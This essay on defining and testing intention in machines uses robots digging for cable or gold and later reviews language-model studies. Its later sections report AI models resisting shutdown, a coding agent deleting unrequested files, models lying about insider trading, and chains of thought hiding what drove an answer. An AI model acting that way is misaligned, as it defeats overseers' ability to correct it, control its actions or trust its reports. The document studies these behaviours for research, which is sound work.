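| REF(a) | The *reference set*, which contains the alternatives to *a* that we want to consider |
| a′ | One of these alternatives |
| O′ ← O′ₐ | Every outcome in O′ is fixed as it would have been if the agent had done *a* |
| Σ | Add up over all s |
| max | Take the best alternative |

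In words, once the outcomes in O′ are guaranteed, some alternative is at least as good for the agent as what it did. Condition (b) excludes side effects, which could otherwise be added to any set that already works. It also requires *a* to have been strictly better than the alternatives to begin with, because the empty set is one of the smaller sets.

Here "digging" means the whole job, including laying the cable, and the only alternative is staying at A, which is worth 0. Digging subtracts 3 from a plan's value. The cable is worth 10 and the gold 0 to both the cable robot and the indifferent robot, and these values are reversed for the robber robot.

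| Robot | Value of digging | Staying, with the cable guaranteed | Staying, with the gold outcome guaranteed | Intends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable robot | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 | 0 | The cable |
| Indifferent robot | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 | 0 | The cable |
| Robber robot | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0 | 10 | The gold |

The cable robot expects no gold from digging, so its guaranteed outcome in the gold column is no gold. The indifferent robot expects gold, but being guaranteed gold would not give it what it was digging for.

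This shows only that the robot intends to affect whether there is a cable. To intend to *bring about* a particular result, the agent must also consider that result possible and value it at least as highly as any other result it thinks the action might have. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a doctor who removes part of a patient's lung in a dangerous attempt to save his life. The doctor intends to affect whether the patient lives, but even if the patient dies, the doctor did not intend his death.

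### A robot that values both

A robot that values the cable at 10 and the gold at 4, and expects to get both by digging, is harder to classify because the answer depends on how much value it loses by digging.

| Cost of digging | Value of digging | Is a guaranteed cable (10) enough? | Is guaranteed gold (4) enough? | Are both (14) enough? | Does it intend the gold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
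| 5 | 9 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 12 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When digging costs 3, the robot would still dig for the gold if somebody had already laid the cable, because the gold is worth more than the cost of digging. It would lose its reason to dig only if both the cable and the gold were guaranteed, so it intends both. When digging costs 5, the robot would stay at A if the cable alone were guaranteed, so it intends the cable and the gold is an unintended benefit.

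The robot intends the gold if digging costs less than 4, does not intend it from 4 to just under 10, and intends it again from 10 to just under 14. In that last range, neither the cable nor the gold alone would justify digging, so the robot needs both. At 14 or more, digging is no better than staying, and the definition no longer applies.

By this definition, the robot intends to take the gold when drilling costs 3 but not when it costs 5, even though its map, values and movements are the same and it would have dug at either cost if there had been no gold. The difference lies in what it would do if it had laid the cable and the gold had not fallen. It would go back for the gold at a cost of 3, provided another attempt also cost 3, but not at a cost of 5. This distinction is useful to an owner who wants to predict the robot's next move.

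The definition is less convincing as an account of why the robot dug on this occasion. Suppose the robot values gold at 4, but its planner worked backwards from the cable, found Dig, and stopped without considering the gold. If Dig has a cost of 3, the definition still implies that the robot intended the gold, because the definition depends on what the robot believes and values, not on how its program reached the decision. A purpose record made during the search would be better evidence of why the robot dug.

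The reference set can also change the answer. Suppose the vault route costs 5 to dig, and a detour that misses the vault also costs 5. The vault route is worth 9 and the detour 5. If the detour is the only alternative we consider, guaranteeing the gold raises its worth to 9, which matches the vault route. The robot then intends the gold but not the cable, since it would have had a cable either way. The two answers are consistent because the robot dug rather than staying at home to get the cable, and took this route rather than the detour to get the gold.

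Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a similar example of someone choosing between two jobs with the same pay, one of which will impress his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he takes that job both for the money and to impress her, but if the alternative is the other job, he takes it only to impress her. They suggest including as alternatives whatever actions would be appropriate from different points of view, such as the usual choice or the socially best one, and accept that people may disagree about the right model.

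Whether the definition counts a means as intended depends on both the reference set and the choice of variables. If the cable robot's only alternative is to stay at A, a guaranteed tunnel is useless to it because nobody would lay the cable, so the definition implies that the robot does not intend the tunnel. If we add the alternative of laying a cable without digging, a guaranteed tunnel makes that alternative worth 10, compared with 7 for digging, and the definition implies that the robot does intend the tunnel.

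A variant of the trolley problem shows how the choice of variables affects what counts as intended. The side track loops back to the main track, so the trolley will stop only if it hits the man on the side track. If the model has separate variables for hitting him and for his death, the person who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If it has one variable for both, the person intends his death. Someone defending the robber robot could try to make the same separation, with one variable for the hole that lets the gold through and another for the damage to the bank's floor.

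### What Ward and colleagues changed

In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward, MacDermott and colleagues kept the idea of a guaranteed outcome but objected that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition allowed agents to intend things they had no power over. In their example, a program recommends videos and gains whenever the user watches. Occasionally the user falls asleep with the app running, which is even better for the program, but its recommendations can't cause this. Because this is the best possible result, the older definition implies that the program intends the user to "watch" while asleep and does not intend the user to watch while awake.

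Ward and colleagues avoid this by guaranteeing an outcome only in some circumstances. They also assess a *policy*, which is a rule for what to do in each situation, rather than a single action. In simplified form, their main condition is

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as under π in the circumstances W].

E[U | π] is the expected utility of the agent's actual policy π, and π′ is an alternative from the reference set. Y is a set of outcomes that includes the outcome in question, and W lists, for each outcome, the circumstances in which it is guaranteed. Both Y and W must be as small as possible. The user who falls asleep does so under any policy, so a guarantee in that case adds nothing and W leaves it out. The program intends the user to watch only in circumstances where its recommendation changes whether the user watches.

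It follows that an agent can intentionally cause only what it believes its decision will affect. The calculation uses the agent's own model of the world, which may be wrong. The cable robot's model contains no vault, so the robot cannot intentionally break into one. Chisholm's driver doesn't intentionally kill his uncle either, because he doesn't know that the pedestrian is his uncle.

Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the causal diagram has a path of arrows from the decision to the outcome and another from the outcome to something the agent values. For the indifferent robot, there is a path from digging to gold but none from gold to anything it values, so it cannot intend the gold, whatever the probabilities and utilities.

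Because it is hard to discover what a trained system believes or values, they add a test based only on behaviour. An experimenter guarantees an outcome in the real environment and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the outcome was part of what the agent intended, again provided that the experimenter guarantees no more than necessary. They prove that this test agrees with the other definition if the agent always finds the best policy after the experimenter's intervention and follows its original policy only when that is strictly better than the alternatives.

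The behavioural test can attribute intention too readily. A thermostat turns the heating off if the room is warm anyway, so by this test it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the test could apply to a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate for systems that more closely resemble rational agents.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses their definition differently, applying it to a system's design. If an algorithm has its structure because that structure causes a certain outcome, the outcome counts as intentional. This makes deception easier to assess before the system runs, but the intention it identifies is arguably the designer's.

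### A definition that a court could use

These definitions come from philosophy and from theories of causation. Ashton instead started from criminal law, and drew up twelve requirements for a definition that would suit an algorithm:

- **Choice and action.** The agent must have been free to act otherwise and must actually do something. It can intend a future result of future actions only if it is committed to those actions.
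- **Foresight.** The agent must be at least potentially aware of the result, its action must cause the result, and it must foresee this. Its own beliefs are what count. The result need not be likely.
- **Means and side effects.** Necessary means are directly intended, and a side effect can be obliquely intended if it is extremely likely.
- **Timing.** Intention depends on the agent's state when it acts, and not on whether it succeeds.

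The requirement of action is meant to exclude daydreams. A person doesn't intend to win the lottery before buying a ticket, and a football spectator cannot intend a victory unless he believes he can do something that would affect the match.

Ashton also lists what a machine must have before the question of intention makes sense, including its own causal model, a plan that can depend on circumstances, and a preference for some state of the world. A program that chooses at random would not qualify. Agents that learn by trial and error without a model of the future are a harder case. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) suggests treating the reward as such an agent's desire, and the higher probability that training gives useful actions as its belief, but acknowledges that "belief" may be too strong a word.

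Ashton's definition of direct intention requires an aim, which can be explicit or implicit. An aim is implicit if the agent had another option that it thought less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends this by saying that it reflects what courts do when they cannot observe a person's thoughts. For example, if someone knowingly fires a loaded gun at another person's head, we don't usually need further proof of what he wanted.

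But taken literally, the implicit rule is too broad for the robots. The indifferent robot could have stayed at A, where it would have been less likely to get any gold, so under this rule it directly intended the gold. The difference between an aim and a foreseen side effect then disappears. The explicit rule keeps this distinction, and we can often inspect a program's goals.

Suppose a company releases a robot with a fixed policy of robbing any vault that appears on its map. Under the commitment requirement in Ashton's account, the robot already has an intention about the future, even if it never comes across a vault. Ashton thinks the English law on attempts might then imply that the robot was committing a crime from the day of its release, and warns that this could cause unexpected problems.

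### Where the tests disagree

The tests disagree most clearly about near-certain side effects. The man who bombs a plane for the insurance would still want to plant the bomb if the passengers were certain to die anyway, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that he did not intend their deaths. Ward and colleagues define only direct intention and give the same answer. Ashton considers this a serious gap because an algorithm is more likely to do criminal harm as a side effect than as an aim. Reporting only that a machine "did not intend" such a harm would be misleading, so a report should also include the probability the machine assigned to the harm.

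Suppose the robber robot's map is out of date, and it digs under a vault that has been empty for years. In the robot's own model, digging leads to gold, so definitions that use that model count it as intending to get gold. Ashton's definition gives the same result, and English law punishes attempts at impossible crimes according to the facts as the accused believed them to be. The deletion test also gives this result if we use the robot's own descriptions of its actions. If we correct those descriptions, the plan never leads to gold, so nothing in it can be a means to getting gold.

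The behavioural test can miss this intention because it guarantees whatever the agent's policy actually produces. Here that is an empty basket, which gives the robot no reason to stay at home.

| Test | Means | Near-certain side effects | Gold in a vault that is really empty | What we must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindner and colleagues | Counted if deleting them can block the goal | Not means | Depends on whose descriptions we use | The plan, its goals and the effects of its actions |
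| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Depends on the variables and alternatives | Not intended | Intended | The agent's beliefs, values and options |
| Ward and colleagues, using beliefs | Intended if another policy could skip the step | Not intended | Intended | The agent's beliefs, values and options |
| Ward and colleagues, using behaviour | Intended if a guarantee changes the policy | Not intended | Can be missed | The real causes at work, and how the agent acts when we change them |
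| Ashton | Directly intended | Obliquely intended | Intended | The agent's beliefs and options, and its aims where they are explicit |

### Early experiments on trained systems

Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural test to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters placed it directly in front of one of these agents, the agent still went to the end of the level. Guaranteeing the coin did not change the agent's behaviour, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. Agents trained with coins in many places, however, no longer headed for the end of the level when the coin was right in front of them.

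This agent resembles the lucky robot. It got the coin in every training level, so an observer could easily have concluded that it was trying to. The two goals could be told apart only by moving the coin. Ward and colleagues did not check every combination of outcomes, as their definition strictly requires, because doing so would have been impractical.

They also gave short demonstrations with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. They recorded its reply to a request, added words implying that some outcome was already guaranteed, and checked whether the meaning of the reply changed.

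| Situation | Added information | Change in the reply | Verdict of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user with a suspected heart attack asks about aspirin | An ambulance is on its way | GPT-4 stops urging the user to call for help and recommends aspirin | It intended the user to get help |
| GPT-4's instructions are to make the user say "banana" | The user says "banana" | It stops hinting | It intended this |
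| The same instructions | The user says "apple" | It continues hinting | It did not intend "apple" |
| A user wants a translation of French instructions for making an explosive | The user already knows how to make it | It refuses to translate | It intended to teach the user to make the explosive |

The last verdict is probably wrong. Ward and colleagues discuss two explanations, and in both, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with an explosive until that sentence named it, in which case the experimenters changed what the model believed. Or it may have recognized the instructions from the start but given more weight to avoiding harm once the user mentioned the explosive. The experimenters would then have changed its priorities, and teaching the user may have been intentional after all.

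In another version of the banana game, the model had to get the user to say "monkey" first, and it wrote that this was a step towards "banana". When the user said "monkey", the model moved on to the next step. This change in behaviour is better evidence of intention than the written reasoning. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticizes researchers who read such reasoning as a direct view of a model's intentions, and compares their work with early attempts to teach apes language.

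### Testing current models

Even with language models much more advanced than GPT-4, it is still difficult to change only one thing at a time with a sentence. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that researchers often establish what a model believes in one setting and assume that it believes the same in another. For instance, a model given a different identity in a prompt may adopt the corresponding beliefs rather than just pretend to hold them.

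A sentence can also change a model's choice without guaranteeing any outcome. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted an agent's reasoning about its next move on a grid and added a sentence asserting that its second choice was correct. In the 201 cases analysed, the agent always switched when the probability of its original choice had been below 70%, and it switched 62.5% of the time even when that probability had been 95% or more. These sentences recommended a particular action, so they were more forceful than the news that an ambulance is coming. Still, a test of intention needs a control, such as a sentence of similar form that leaves the outcome open, and the researchers included a neutral sentence of this kind.

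Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, designed experiments on deception with similar problems in mind. He begins with a machine that flips coins to decide whether to trade on inside information and whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it will trade and deny it, though nothing in the machine selects the denial because it misleads anyone. A language model can produce a lie in a similar way, because it scores each possible next word and a random draw can pick one with a low score. Shkolnikov therefore looks at the scores before the draw. If the honest answer scored higher, the lie was more like a slip than a choice.

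Even a real preference for the false answer may have nothing to do with deceiving. Shkolnikov compares two situations:

| What the model did | The false answer | Does the falsehood protect its gains? |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on inside information | "I did not trade" | Yes |
| Did not trade | "I did trade" | No |

A model that is bad at reporting would favour false answers whether or not they gave it an advantage. If a model favours them only when they give it an advantage, this is evidence that the advantage helps cause the lie. Shkolnikov tested two families of models in a guessing game and a stock-trading scenario. Some behaviour that looked deceptive arose without the suspected mechanism, but in other tests, what the listener knew did affect the model's preference for a misleading answer. He adds that even this doesn't show that the model developed the strategy itself, since the strategy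 may have come from the prompt or from training.

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) also separates deceptive intention from deceptive behaviour. According to Shkolnikov, it gives models ordinary puzzles about whether one person can contact another through a chain of links, and treats errors that go mostly in one direction as a sign of a hidden preference. To meet Shkolnikov's standard for intention, the researchers would also have to show that the model gains something from the error and makes it less often when the gain disappears.

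Experimenters have also varied the instructions in tests where a model resists being shut down. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was trying to finish its task, and that its resistance vanished when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers thirteen models, also found that the wording and position of the instruction affected resistance. A more direct test of purpose would be to complete the task for the model before the shutdown. A model that resists only to finish its task should then have no reason to resist.

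Researchers can also test intention by changing a model's internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put a word into the reply of one of Anthropic's Claude models and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model typically answered, correctly, that it had not. The researchers then used *concept injection*, which adds a pattern of activity associated with a concept to the model's internal state. This could change whether the model regarded the word as intentional, so its answer was not based on the visible text alone. The experiment also shows that a model can sincerely misremember intending a word that somebody else wrote.

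Outside the laboratory, investigators often have only a record of what an agent did. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes scoring such a record for the agent's degree of agency and for evidence of intention. If the agency score is too low or the evidence is ambiguous, the next step is to generate similar situations and observe how the agent behaves across them. What this can reveal is limited. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent acts on an internal model of the world, and derives bounds on how well anyone could predict its actions in new environments from its behaviour alone.

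*Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects real incidents, gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent may have been pursuing a goal of its own, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten its instructions. The study's classifier is instructed to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. If the agent's owner kept copies of the files and the instructions, a better approach is to rerun the agent with the suspected goal already achieved. For example, an agent that deleted the files to free disk space should leave them alone on a disk with plenty of room.

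## Whether a stored purpose is the machine's own intention

Tests of this kind can show what a system is doing something for. A sceptic can accept every result and still deny that the purpose is the machine's own. For the robber robot, the argument runs:

1. A designer or user supplied the goal "gold in the basket".
2. The symbols that store this goal mean something to the people who wrote them, but nothing to the program.
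3. To have an intention of its own, an agent needs a goal that is its own and that means something to it.
4. So the robber robot has no intention of its own.
5. Stealing requires such an intention. So the robber robot steals no more than the cable robot does, and the only thief is its user.

### Hopeful names for program parts

A programmer can call any part of a program GOAL. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, mocked such labels as "wishful mnemonics". Researchers who name parts of a program UNDERSTAND, GOAL, BELIEVE or KNOW may have no evidence that the parts do what those words mean (Envisioning, *Wishful Mnemonics*, 2026). McDermott suggested using a meaningless name such as G0034 instead and seeing whether anybody still believed that the part understood something.

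In *Why Conniving is Better than Planning*, Sussman and McDermott complained in the early 1970s that PLANNER's basic commands had "powerful names whose power is only superficial". They also thought its automatic backtracking made programs inefficient and hid from users what was going on.

Suppose somebody applies McDermott's remedy to the robber robot, replacing GOAL: (IN GOLD BASKET) with G0034: (G1 G2 G3) throughout the program. The robot still digs the same tunnel. An engineer who has never seen the original names can trace the program and find that its search starts from whatever G0034 contains, and that the robot tries again if the pattern is still missing after it digs. G0034 is therefore a goal in the narrow sense of a description that the program is set to make true. In the indifferent robot's program, (G1 G2 G3) would appear only as a prediction. McDermott's warning is a good reason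 to ignore the labels, but it doesn't show that they describe nothing in the program.

### Borrowed meaning

The renaming does not settle what G2 stands for. According to a common argument, symbols in a machine have only *derived* meaning, like the word "vault" on a map, which means a vault because people use it that way. The owner of a planning program could read G2 as flour and G3 as a lorry, and nothing in the calculation would show that this was wrong.

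This is convincing for a program that only prints plans. But the robber robot also has a drill, a map and a sensor that adds (G1 G2 G3) to its database when gold lands in the basket. Anyone who read G2 as flour would wrongly predict when the pattern appears and what the robot does next. The symbol's connection with gold therefore doesn't depend entirely on a reader. This doesn't amount to understanding gold, because the sensor might also respond to brass and the program contains nothing about money or ownership.

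Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, suggests a subtler way in which a program depends on people. A mathematical definition of the greatest common divisor becomes a specification when somebody takes it to govern a program. If the program's output then disagrees with the definition, we change the program. But if somebody finds the program on a scrap of paper and guesses that it computes greatest common divisors, the same definition is a theory about the program, and we change the theory if the two disagree. In the same way, if the robber robot's basket is empty, we say that the robot has failed if we took "the robot gets gold" as a specification, or that we were wrong about what it does if we took the sentence as a theory.

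If a robot monitors its own plan, its behavior partly settles whether the stored purpose is its own, without our interpretation. When the basket is empty, the robber robot's program keeps the goal and changes the plan, just as a programmer keeps a specification and changes the program. People built the robot to work this way, but that objection concerns where the goal came from.

### Supplied goals

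People get goals from others too. A burglar whose employer tells him which vault to empty is still a burglar. The sceptic can reply that the burglar was free to refuse and took the job for a reason of his own, such as the pay. This seems right, but the question then becomes whether an agent can weigh a goal against its other concerns and reject it, wherever the goal came from. Sloman's design, which stores principles and preferences alongside purposes, could do some of this, but the robber robot, as described, could not.

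Dennett raised a further objection in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). If a robot's purposes are borrowed because somebody designed it to serve their own ends, then ours are borrowed too, since natural selection shaped our brains to spread our genes. The sceptic can answer that natural selection has no intentions for us to borrow. Still, the objection makes it harder to argue from a machine's origin alone that its purposes are not its own.

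Berkich replies to a more careful version of the sceptical argument, which the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker published in 1981. Baker held that to form an intention is to think, with endorsement, something like "I shall do A", and that no machine can think of itself as "I". A person can have information about himself without realizing that he is the person it describes. Oedipus, for example, could demand that somebody find the killer of Laius without realizing that he was the killer. Baker thought that a machine has only this third-person kind of information about itself, and that no amount of it adds up to a first-person thought.

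Berkich thinks this asks too much even of people. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before escaping from a sabre-toothed tiger would lose seconds he needed. Davidson's conditions for acting with an intention don't include such a thought. They require the agent to believe that by doing one thing it will do another, but Berkich argues that an agent can have this belief about itself without being self-conscious.

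He also thinks Baker's picture of programs was too simple. She treated every machine like a toy car that follows the notches on a plastic disk, so that whoever cut the notches has already decided the route. But a machine can gather information through sensors, learn by trial and error, or write new programs. Mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, but the rovers mapped the ground and chose their own routes. Similarly, the robber robot's user asked for gold, and the planner worked out that it needed a tunnel.

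Berkich argues that an artefact could act of its own accord without being conscious, and he says the rovers formed intentions of the crudest sort. He grants that it would take further argument to show that a computer can have beliefs and attitudes at all.

### The blue-minimizing robot

Dennett holds that a system has a purpose if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires, an approach he called the *intentional stance*. People playing against a chess program take this stance when they ignore its code and assume that it wants to win and will find good moves. Sloman contrasts this with his own *designer stance*, which looks at what the parts of a system do within its design. He points out that Dennett's stance presumes rationality, but insects and microbes have parts that work well without it.

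*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (Alexander, 2011) describes an imaginary robot that is a useful test for these views. The robot moves forward and sweeps a camera across the scene. Whenever the amount of blue in the image passes a threshold, it fires a laser at the blue area and then moves on. Anyone watching would conclude that it aims to rid the world of blue objects, but its program contains no description of a world with less blue in it.

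Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector produces a blue hologram. The robot fires through the hologram every time and ignores the projector, although destroying the projector is the only way to get rid of the blue. If someone puts a colour-inverting lens over its camera, the robot shoots yellow objects instead and does not try to prevent or correct this. Alexander concludes that the robot's builders had the goal of reducing blue, and that the robot only executes a behaviour.

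On Dennett's view, the robot aims to reduce blue to the extent that assuming it has this aim helps us predict what it does. The assumption works well among ordinary blue objects but fails in the room with the projector. We could instead attribute a narrower aim to the robot, such as shooting whatever looks blue through its present camera, but this only restates the program and doesn't help us predict anything new. The robber robot is a better candidate for having an aim, because we can predict from that aim alone that it will use an existing tunnel, try again if no gold falls, and stop once it has the gold.

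Stout (1991), in *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, likewise makes an agent's intentions depend on how it would behave in any number of hypothetical situations, rather than starting from inner mental states. But he also requires a real causal process that adapts its results to what there is good reason to do. The laser robot's process does not adapt in this way. If it did, the robot would have turned on the projector.

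On Sloman's approach, we would examine the robot's internal design. The laser robot has a threshold and a rule for firing, but it has no way to check whether a shot has reduced the amount of blue, no store of purposes and no process-purpose index. It therefore lacks the purpose of reducing blue, even in places where it does so very effectively. This approach distinguishes it from the robber robot more clearly than prediction does, but it requires us to understand the design, which may be very difficult if nobody designed the system part by part.

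The example also shows that Berkich's point about sensors is not enough by itself to show that a machine has its own intention. The laser robot gets the position of every target from its camera, not its programmer, so it isn't like the toy car with the notched disk. But it doesn't meet Davidson's conditions, because it contains neither a favourable attitude towards reducing blue nor a belief that firing will reduce it. The rovers came closer because they used what they sensed to compare different ways of reaching a destination.

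### Records, control and blame

The sceptic confuses three questions that can have different answers: whether a system has a purpose record, whether that record controls what the system does, and whether we can blame the system.

| Agent | Does it have a record of its purpose? | Does the record control what it does? | Can we blame it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-minimizing robot | No | No | No |
| Robot that labels every command "for the cable" by default | Yes | No | No |
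| Robber robot with a working index | Yes | Yes | Not for that reason alone |
| Nine-year-old who plans to take a watch, and takes it | Yes, in memory | Yes | Not under criminal law |
| Adult who does the same | Yes, in memory | Yes | Yes |

In England and Wales, a child under ten cannot be guilty of a crime. This is true even if a nine-year-old carefully planned to steal a watch, waited until the room was empty and hid the watch afterwards. If an adult sent the child to take it, the law treats the adult as the thief and the child as an *innocent agent*. The sceptic wants a similar result for the robber robot and its user. We can accept that result and still agree that the robot was digging for the gold.

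Berkich reports that Baker later distinguished minimal, rational and moral agency. A dog that wants a bone, remembers where the bone is and digs there is a minimal agent. It reasons from its own point of view without having any concept of itself. If the bone belongs to the dog next door, the first dog still digs with a purpose, but we don't accuse it of theft. Baker reserved moral agency for persons, who can think of themselves in the first person. Berkich objects that she does not explain how children get from one kind of agency to another. Without such an explanation, it is hard to say what an engineer would have to add to a robot before we could blame it.

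For a stored purpose to be the machine's own intention, the machine would presumably have to be able to recognize reasons against an action and be moved by them. The robber robot's program represents a vault and some gold but not an owner, so the robot cannot take the bank's rights into account. An engineer could add a rule against taking other people's property. But if the robot broke the rule, we would probably look for a fault to repair rather than accuse it of dishonesty, which the definition of theft also requires.

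"Stealing" can therefore mean two things. If it only describes what the digging is for, the robber robot steals and the cable robot doesn't. If it is an accusation, neither robot steals, and the sceptic is right that the only thief is the user. The case is harder when a user asks the robot only for money and does not foresee that its planner will find the vault. The user did not intend a theft, and we cannot blame the robot for one. There may be no thief, though the user or the manufacturer may have been careless.

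### Stated reasons in trained models

Language models have no purpose record written by a designer. Training adjusts a model's many numerical settings to improve its outputs, and nobody enters a goal for each step. However, many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. It often resembles the answers that Anscombe's man at the pump gives to "Why?", so it might serve as a purpose record, but only if it includes what actually led to the answer.

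Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested this on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with various hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was a claim that a Stanford professor believed this answer was correct, and another was a claim that it came from unauthorized access to the answer key. The models switched to the answer in the hint in 10,276 cases. A separate model judged that the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 7,161 of these cases (69.7%) and left out the hint's influence in the rest.

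The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another. It was 79.4% when the hint was a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 35.5% when the hint was that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. A different method of judging the same cases gave an overall rate of 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's study but only 39% in an earlier one, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. The rate at which models omit what influenced them therefore varies, but omissions were common by either method.

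Users who see only the final answer learn even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4% of 10,506 similar cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not, while the reverse happened in 0.5%.

Sometimes a model's written reasoning justifies an answer it already has. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a hint that the answer to a calculation was 4, and then produced an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. Like a planner, the model worked backwards, but it was looking for reasons to support an answer rather than actions to reach a goal.

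A hint can influence a model's answer without giving the model a purpose. The model may have used the professor's opinion as evidence, or the opinion may have merely caused the answer, as a face at the window can cause someone to knock over a cup. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, come closer to testing for a purpose. They gave 15 models clues to a user's preferences, such as political views, and looked for reasoning that included a decision to tailor the answer to the user, not just a mention of the clue. Among answers that matched the preference, the reasoning of all 15 models included such a decision less often when the clue came through a software tool, for example in retrieved emails, than when it was in the user's own message. Such decisions also appeared less often when the models had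 to infer the preference.

Given these results, a model's failure to mention a purpose is only weak evidence that it didn't have one. If a model running the robber robot explains its digging without mentioning gold, it may still have been digging for gold. People's explanations of their own behavior can be unreliable too. In an experiment that the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the one on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason.

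Anscombe thought that we normally know what we are intentionally doing without observing ourselves. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether two small language models had a similar advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They trained each model to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own behaviour, and trained the other model on the same data. Each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did. Alexander similarly imagines giving the blue-minimizing robot an intelligent side module that can learn about the robot only by watching it. The module might sincerely report that the robot is on a quest to rid the world of blue.

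There is also evidence that models' explanations help predict their answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had other models predict how 18 models would answer slightly altered questions. Seeing a model's own explanation of its original answer reduced the predictors' errors by 11% to 37%. It also helped more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even a stronger model, which suggests that models have some self-knowledge. This conflicts with Karvonen and colleagues' findings, though they used much smaller models and a different test. Still, 5% to 15% of the explanations misled every predictor.

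A model's answer to "Why?" is therefore best treated as a hypothesis and checked with behavioural tests. In one of Mayne and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. If those had been its only reasons, exchanging the men and the women would not have changed its choice, but when the researchers did so, the model chose to swerve.
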